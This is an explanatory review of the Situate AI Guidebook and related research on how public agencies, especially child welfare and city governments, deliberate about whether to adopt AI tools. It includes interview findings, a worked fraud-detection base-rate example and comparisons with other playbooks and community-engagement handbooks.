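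Many AI tools also reach cities without a formal purchase. Employees can use free chatbots or buy cheap subscriptions on a government card, and a city can adopt a contract that another government has already signed. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, give the example of New Orleans, where the public learned in 2018 that police had been using predictive software donated by the company Palantir. Because the software was a gift, it did not go through the usual checks, and key officials and council members did not know about it. The researchers say that most resources for responsible purchasing do not apply to the majority of AI that cities acquire. Their 19 interviews show several ways that AI can bypass purchasing rules, but can't establish that most of it does.

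How an agency gets an AI tool affects what it can deliberate about early on. An agency that builds its own tool can debate what the tool should predict. If it buys a finished product, the vendor has usually made that choice, and the agency can mainly decide whether to accept it. If a feature arrives in a software update, the agency may have no decision to discuss.

### Courts and lawyers

Child welfare agencies also answer to courts. One frontline worker had piloted a tool to help decide whether children in care could go home. Workers there predicted that attorneys would cite the agency's own software to argue in court that a family "would probably be just fine", even when the workers knew of drug use or violence in the home. One agency tries to prevent such misreadings by printing an explanation of what a score does and does not indicate.

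Participants called this misuse, and sometimes it would be. But a parent's attorney could reasonably ask why the judge shouldn't hear about a score that the agency considers good enough to guide its own decisions.

Some attorneys had advised agencies not to build a decision tool at all, because its output could become evidence in a lawsuit against them. Participants disagreed about whether to involve lawyers earlier. Several wanted to, because statutes govern so much of child welfare and they had mostly met lawyers after something went wrong. The manager who told the story about the director preferred to avoid lawyers because "they only consider the risks and not the benefits."

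The manager has a point, since advice meant to protect an agency from lawsuits will not always be best for families. But Michigan's fraud detector is a good argument for involving lawyers, because one who saw the plan in time could have pointed out that it ignored intent.

### Reaching the people an agency serves

The agencies mostly had little or no contact with impacted community members. One agency had an outside research committee, including parent advocates and people who had been in foster care, that commented on the ethics of its tools. Another had nothing similar and was working out how to start. Its staff did not know whom to invite, whether they could pay people, or how to earn their trust. They were considering meeting on evenings and weekends, because meetings during office hours would exclude many of the people they wanted to hear from.

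These problems look solvable, since the Pittsburgh housing study had dealt with several of them. One agency leader had watched people without technical training sit through meetings without understanding the discussion. The study's comic strips also partly address this difficulty, which may have come from the meetings themselves.

Sharing power with communities is harder. One developer worried about "mining people for their opinions", and said that letting a community help shape a predictive model still felt foreign to the agency. The same person thought taking part would be more emotionally taxing for community members than for staff. Another described well-meaning analysts who listened to residents but did not understand what they heard.

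It is unclear how much officials want this involvement. They discussed it mostly during an exercise about what ought to happen, in front of researchers who favor public participation. The three people the paper identifies as interested all worked in research and development, while the only agency leader it quotes on the subject had doubts about the meetings. The people who could approve a budget for evening sessions may therefore be less interested than those who would run them.

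Kawakami and colleagues suspect, from earlier research and informal conversations with leaders elsewhere, that the three agencies they studied were relatively advanced in their thinking about AI and its responsible use. If so, agencies with less interest in the subject probably do even less to involve the public.

### What the authors recommend

To address these obstacles, Kawakami and colleagues want researchers to persuade agency leaders that participation is worth the trouble, using case studies and measurements of, for example, worker satisfaction or public opinion. They also want researchers to make existing methods easier for agencies to find. Most current training is for the workers who use the tools, and they want leaders and managers to be trained too, in how to respond to workers' concerns and how to tell real participation from a show of it. Finally, they ask for toolkits that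 help with social and political tasks, such as learning the history of the place where a tool will operate, because toolkits that treat ethics as technical work may reinforce the belief that only technical staff can contribute.

Most of this is sensible, but the first item assumes that the benefits exist. A fair test would also have to be able to show that participation made little difference.

The researchers' recommendations for policymakers respond to a complaint about federal guidance. The city that bought its AI tools set its testing priorities using the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. But one official there found many AI guidelines "very aspirational and not very realistic" for a city. They assume, for instance, that the city employs someone to audit algorithms against standards, but that job often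 does not exist, and the standards do not exist yet. The researchers therefore want local agencies to be able to tell the federal government when guidance is unworkable, and ideally to ask for money to follow it. They also propose federal funding for research that tries out participatory methods inside real agencies, and a national collection of case studies.

They suggest connecting the levels of government through a federal technology unit that would test standards together with local agencies. Their model was the US Digital Service, set up in 2014 to improve federal use of information technology. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, an executive order of January 20, 2025 renamed it the US DOGE Service and moved it out of the White House budget office, making it a separate unit within the Executive Office of the President. The order also created a temporary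 organization inside it to advance the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) initiatives. The temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026, but the order did not abolish the wider unit. In April 2026 one of the unit's directors told FedScoop (2026) that it had roughly 90 employees across agencies and was "actively growing".

The unit still works on modernizing software, but orders issued in early 2025 also gave some of its staff a part in shrinking the federal workforce, cutting regulations and reducing spending. GAO's list of the unit's responsibilities does not include helping counties or cities test AI standards. The original unit worked mainly with federal agencies, so it was only a partial model for the proposal. Its history shows that a president can redirect such a unit in a day, though it doesn't show that the proposal is a bad idea.

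The policy recommendations also omit the city official's most direct request. The official doubted that companies would follow voluntary guidelines and wanted federal requirements, so that a vendor could not simply move on to a less scrupulous customer. None of the recommendations would oblige a vendor to disclose anything. Johnson and colleagues come closer to the official's request, since they question whether purchasing power alone can discipline the market and raise direct regulation of vendors as an alternative.

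Local governments have begun to help each other through the Government AI Coalition, a grassroots network. It offers its members a factsheet for vendors to fill in, with questions about training data and test results, and contract language that would let a government monitor and audit a tool. Several of the seven cities have used parts of these documents, usually the parts that matter most to them. Vendors have often declined to complete the factsheet, citing their intellectual property.

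## The Situate AI Guidebook and how to use it

Developers told Kawakami and colleagues that they spent a lot of time correcting their models for bias but had no structured occasion to discuss the social and ethical side of a proposal beforehand. The Situate AI Guidebook is meant to provide one, with questions, a procedure for discussing them and a template for writing up the result. It is for agency staff deciding whether to go ahead with an AI tool and, if so, what to plan for.

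### How the team made it

From November 2022 to June 2023 the team worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven community advocates. Most came from four public agencies and three advocacy groups. The agencies gave the researchers access to only a few frontline workers, so the team recruited others elsewhere, including social work students with field experience. Three of the agencies had already deployed AI tools, and at least one had abandoned a tool.

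Each participant picked a familiar kind of decision, such as whether to develop a proposed algorithm or adopt one that someone else had built. They listed what an agency should discuss before seeing the questions that earlier participants had suggested. This order made it harder for people to just agree with the existing list. The structure still came partly from the researchers, who had drawn the first eight topic headings from earlier literature.

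The Situate AI Guidebook is based on two design principles. The first is to make people examine their own assumptions, so the guidebook avoids simple yes-or-no questions to keep the discussion from becoming a compliance exercise. The second is to make the process practical enough to fit how an agency already works.

The published list follows the first principle only loosely. "Can we mitigate biases in the model?" and "Do benefits outweigh the harms?" are both yes-or-no questions. But each topic has a general prompt about what evidence supports the group's answer, which should help if the facilitator keeps returning to it.

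### The questions

The paper counts 132 questions under four topics. The examples below are paraphrases.

| Topic | Questions | Minimum attendees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | Leaders, developers, frontline workers, community members | If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems might it cause elsewhere? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Developers, frontline workers, community members, legal experts | Can the people it affects take legal action? |
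| Data and modeling constraints | 18 | Developers | Has the definition of the data changed over time? |
| Organizational governance | 24 | Leaders, developers, frontline workers | Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? |

The headings in the online draft give 55, 54, 20 and 24 instead. The exact number matters little because the list repeats some questions. The question of whether the tool optimizes what the agency cares about or what the community cares about appears three times.

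A more serious weakness of the attendance list is that it requires only developers to attend the data discussion. One question in that discussion is whether "reunification" in child welfare has always meant returning a child to a parent. A long-serving caseworker may well know this better than a developer, so it would help to invite one.

The list also has no questions about vendors, contracts, or what a tool will cost to build and run. This is a large gap for the many cities that buy their AI tools. An agency buying a tool could add questions about what the vendor will disclose and whether the contract allows the agency to stop using the product.

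### Running a discussion

The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses one or more topics and invites people to a workshop. The goals topic has 52 questions, more than most groups could get through in one meeting, so the guidebook marks one or two in each subsection as recommended, which cuts the list to 19. Attendees can swap in other questions. The facilitator takes notes on answers and disagreements. If the group can't settle a question, or doesn't know enough to answer it, the facilitator helps them identify what they need to learn and returns to the question later.

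The facilitator then writes a report in four parts: the recommendation, the main reasons for it, any follow-up tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each. The group can meet again as people complete the tasks. Next, the agency publishes the report, holds public meetings and opens an online forum for anonymous comments. Finally, it tells the public what people said and what it will do about their concerns.

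This last stage is the least developed, and Kawakami and colleagues say it needs more research and resources. It also comes rather late. One community advocate complained that agencies tend to collect feedback when "the tool is already created". Under the guidebook, the tool does not exist yet at this stage, but staff have already agreed on a recommendation, or at least written one down.

People using the guidebook do not have to agree with each other. In the original design, everyone at the workshop had to agree before the project could move forward. Participants said this was impractical, because staff have different values and goals, and unnecessary, because they mainly wanted to learn where people disagreed most strongly so that they could change the proposal.

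Dropping the consensus rule was probably right, since in a hierarchy such a rule mostly pressures junior staff to give way. But the process doesn't specify whose recommendation goes into the report when people disagree. It will often be the director's, which leaves the section on counter-arguments as the main protection for everyone else.

Frontline workers had different ideas about attendance. One wanted the agency to require it, because busy colleagues would otherwise skip the meetings and the volunteers might not include people with marginalized identities. The same worker thought many social workers would find it daunting to object in front of other staff. This worker and another suggested that frontline workers first meet separately and write down their concerns. Some wanted to then send a single representative to the main workshop, which would spare the others but leave one person to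 face the leaders and developers alone. The researchers suggest piloting different arrangements.

A leader at an agency that had not yet started developing AI tools wanted a looser process, in which any staff member could discuss a few questions with whomever they liked, as part of a "culture of improvement". This would take less effort and might reach more people, but it would leave no written record of the objections.

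Kawakami and colleagues give four criteria for success. The guidebook should:

- make it easier for staff in different jobs to talk to each other about AI
- bring up early what resources a tool will need
- make social and ethical considerations a top priority in deciding whether to go ahead
- get agencies to design tools around the work, so that workers don't have to fit a finished tool into it

These aims are reasonable, but an agency could make progress on all of them and still approve a bad tool. A better test would be whether agencies that use the guidebook reject or change more of the proposals that would have failed. That is hard to measure because nobody finds out how a rejected tool would have performed.

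### An example: looking for fraud that nobody suspects

One developer in the study said that agency leaders began with "a bunch of different potential places an algorithm might fit in" and eventually asked for a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected it. The developer thought that the leaders saw the model as "this cool thing we could do", and that it would produce more referrals than anyone could investigate. In what seems to be the same case, the developer's team tried to talk the leaders out of it because the model would subject too many honest people to intrusive investigations.

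Suppose the agency has 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are fraudulent and 9,900 are honest. If the model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of the honest cases, it makes 90 correct referrals and 990 false ones, so only one referral in twelve is right. For at least half of the referrals to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than about 0.9% of the honest cases.

The problem is mostly that fraud is rare. If the agency ran the same model on 1,000 cases where someone had already reported a concern, and 20% were fraudulent, it would flag 180 fraudulent cases and 80 honest ones. 69% of the referrals would then be right.

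A group discussing the goals topic should find the problem when it reaches the question "How rare is the event we are trying to predict?" Another question is about the evidence that the problem exists at all, which would be awkward for leaders with no estimate of undetected fraud. A third is about what a false positive means for the people it affects, and how heavily to weigh it. The facilitator should make sure all three are on the agenda, since the recommended set covers only 19 of the 52 questions.

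The question about a perfect tool is of limited help because it leaves out the errors a real tool would make. A perfect tool would make 100 correct referrals and no false ones. The guidebook also has no question that directly covers how many referrals the staff have time to investigate, which was the developer's main objection, so a question about that is worth adding.

With the same invented figures, the report might look like this:

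| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not build the model as proposed. |
| Main reasons | Eleven of every twelve referrals would concern honest people, and investigations are intrusive. Nobody knows how much unsuspected fraud there is. |
| Follow-up tasks | Analysts estimate the fraud rate from past cases. Investigators work out how many more referrals they could handle each month. |
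| Counter-argument 1 | The model would find 90 frauds that the agency now misses. *Response:* It would, but at the cost of 990 false referrals. Reconsider if a test on old records shows that it flags fewer than 1% of honest cases. |
| Counter-argument 2 | A flag could trigger a quick check of the records instead of an investigation. *Response:* This might work. It needs a new proposal that names who does the check and guarantees that nobody loses benefits in the meantime. |

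The second counter-argument is stronger. Flags that are right one time in twelve may be tolerable if each check takes two minutes and the claimant never hears about it, but they were not tolerable in Michigan, where the system could turn a flag into a fraud finding without human review.

The developer's team had spotted the problem without a guidebook, but they had no process for putting their objection to the leaders in writing and requiring a response. In cases like this, the report template may be more useful than the 132 questions.

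### Does anyone use it?

Nobody has shown that the guidebook improves decisions. The 2024 paper reports what people thought of drafts, not what happened when an agency used the guidebook on a real proposal. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge this and say the agencies they worked with planned to run pilots.

There is no sign of a published pilot since then. In December 2025, the project's web page, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues' *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), was still on version 1 and labelled "Work-In-Progress". A CV that Kawakami had online in February 2026 lists no pilot, evaluation or second version. An agency may have used the guidebook without making that public. Researchers cite it, for instance in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what AI vendors report about their own products, but these citations don't show that any agency has used it.

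An agency that uses the guidebook can still ignore the result. Publishing the report would make ignoring it embarrassing, but the agency also decides whether to publish. Kawakami and colleagues reply that outside pressure may be necessary, and noted in 2024 that the US did not require agencies to document early deliberation. They suggested showing how the guidebook fits the NIST risk management framework, and planned to match its questions to the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. This might help an agency that already wants to follow the framework, but it won't do much about other agencies because the framework is voluntary.

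State and local requirements are still uneven. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a few states have set up decision processes for certain AI systems, but too many leaders go straight to how to use AI without asking whether they should. San Diego County's *Artificial intelligence* page describes a policy that commits the county to risk reviews, human review of outputs and a public inventory. Sonoma County's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Use Authorizations & Restrictions* (2026) explains that the county's IT department and lawyers review tools for security and compliance. A security review could catch a chatbot that leaks personal data but might still approve a fraud model that nobody needs.

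The City of San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* is closer to the guidebook. It advises staff to first confirm that a problem needs AI, and to have an evaluation plan before a pilot starts. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) makes a clear purpose the first principle for state and local agencies that want to use AI agents. *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state's local governments* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that the authority released a playbook in November 2026 for cities and counties, especially those without AI teams. The idea of asking questions early has clearly spread, though not necessarily because of the guidebook.

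### Bringing in the community

The guidebook lists community members among the minimum attendees for two of its four topics, but the team wrote this version for conversations among agency staff. An agency that follows the attendance list will therefore invite community members to a discussion that nobody has adapted for them. This is odd, because community advocates were the project's largest group of participants. Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and leave a community version to future work. The advocates had already told them that such a version would need pay for people's time, a choice between meetings and online forums, and a follow-up on what came of the conversation.

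The *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2026 by the GovAI Coalition, fills part of this gap. The coalition, a network of governments that also drafted the factsheet for vendors, included over 850 public agencies in August 2025 by its own count. Agencies using the handbook are asked to decide how much power to offer residents, on a scale from informing them, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to letting them make the final decision. They are also asked to state who will make that decision and how public input will influence it. Agencies that answer these questions honestly will at least avoid promising residents more influence than they intend to give.

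Unlike the guidebook, the handbook has examples from real projects. When San José was testing software that detects road hazards from images, residents and advocacy groups raised privacy concerns, so the city removed the detection of homeless encampments and graffiti from the test and began with potholes and trash. In 2024, Portland held introductory sessions on AI in English and Spanish before asking residents how the city should use it. The coalition, which San José founded, wrote these accounts itself and is unlikely to dwell on failures.

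The handbook is less firm than the guidebook about whether to build a tool at all. It supports giving residents a say in which uses an agency pursues, but one of its arguments for persuading reluctant leaders is that early engagement "streamlines" AI implementation, which assumes that the project will go ahead. A typical round of engagement takes two to six months, so an agency that wants residents at its first workshop has to start well before it has a proposal ready.

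### Comparing several ideas at once

The guidebook's process examines one proposal at a time, so an agency may approve a mediocre idea because it hasn't compared it with a better one. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which Holstein co-wrote, tested a method for comparing several ideas. Fifteen industry professionals, in four teams, pretended to work for an education company and assessed six AI ideas. A card for each idea listed who would pay for it, use it and run it, whom it would affect, and what data it needed. Participants spent about five minutes rating each idea on 15 questions. Each team then placed the ideas on a chart of risk against benefit.

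All four teams gave the same two ideas the worst rating: a system for grading teachers and one that watches students' faces for signs of cheating. They agreed quickly about risks but argued more about benefits, often over who would get them. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had drawn the high-risk ideas partly from a database of AI incidents, so the bad ones may have been easy to spot. Nobody's job or budget was at stake, either. Most participants said they had no part in choosing new products at work, and the few who did said board members or investors often overruled them.

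An agency could first compare ideas this way, then use the guidebook to evaluate the best one. The 15 questions cover the costs of building and running a tool, which the guidebook omits. The fraud model would also compare poorly with a more mundane alternative, such as software that saves applicants from repeating their story to every office.

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which Holstein co-authored, analyzes 774 AI cases and presents seven charts for spotting ideas that need better performance than a model can realistically deliver. The invented fraud model is a good example because it wrongly flags 10% of honest cases and would need to flag fewer than 1%.

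A University of Washington team has studied how to get people to use such tools. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 24 cards that help designers weigh values against possible harms while they are still thinking up an AI product. Thirty designers tried a first version on its own website and valued the content, but said it was too separate from their everyday work. The team rebuilt it inside FigJam, an online whiteboard that designers already use, and studied it with twelve designers, who said it helped them anticipate harms. These findings show what designers thought of the cards, but not whether the cards led to better products. The complaint about the website probably applies to the guidebook too. An agency could respond in the same way by adding a few of the guidebook's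 questions to the form its staff already fill in to request new software.
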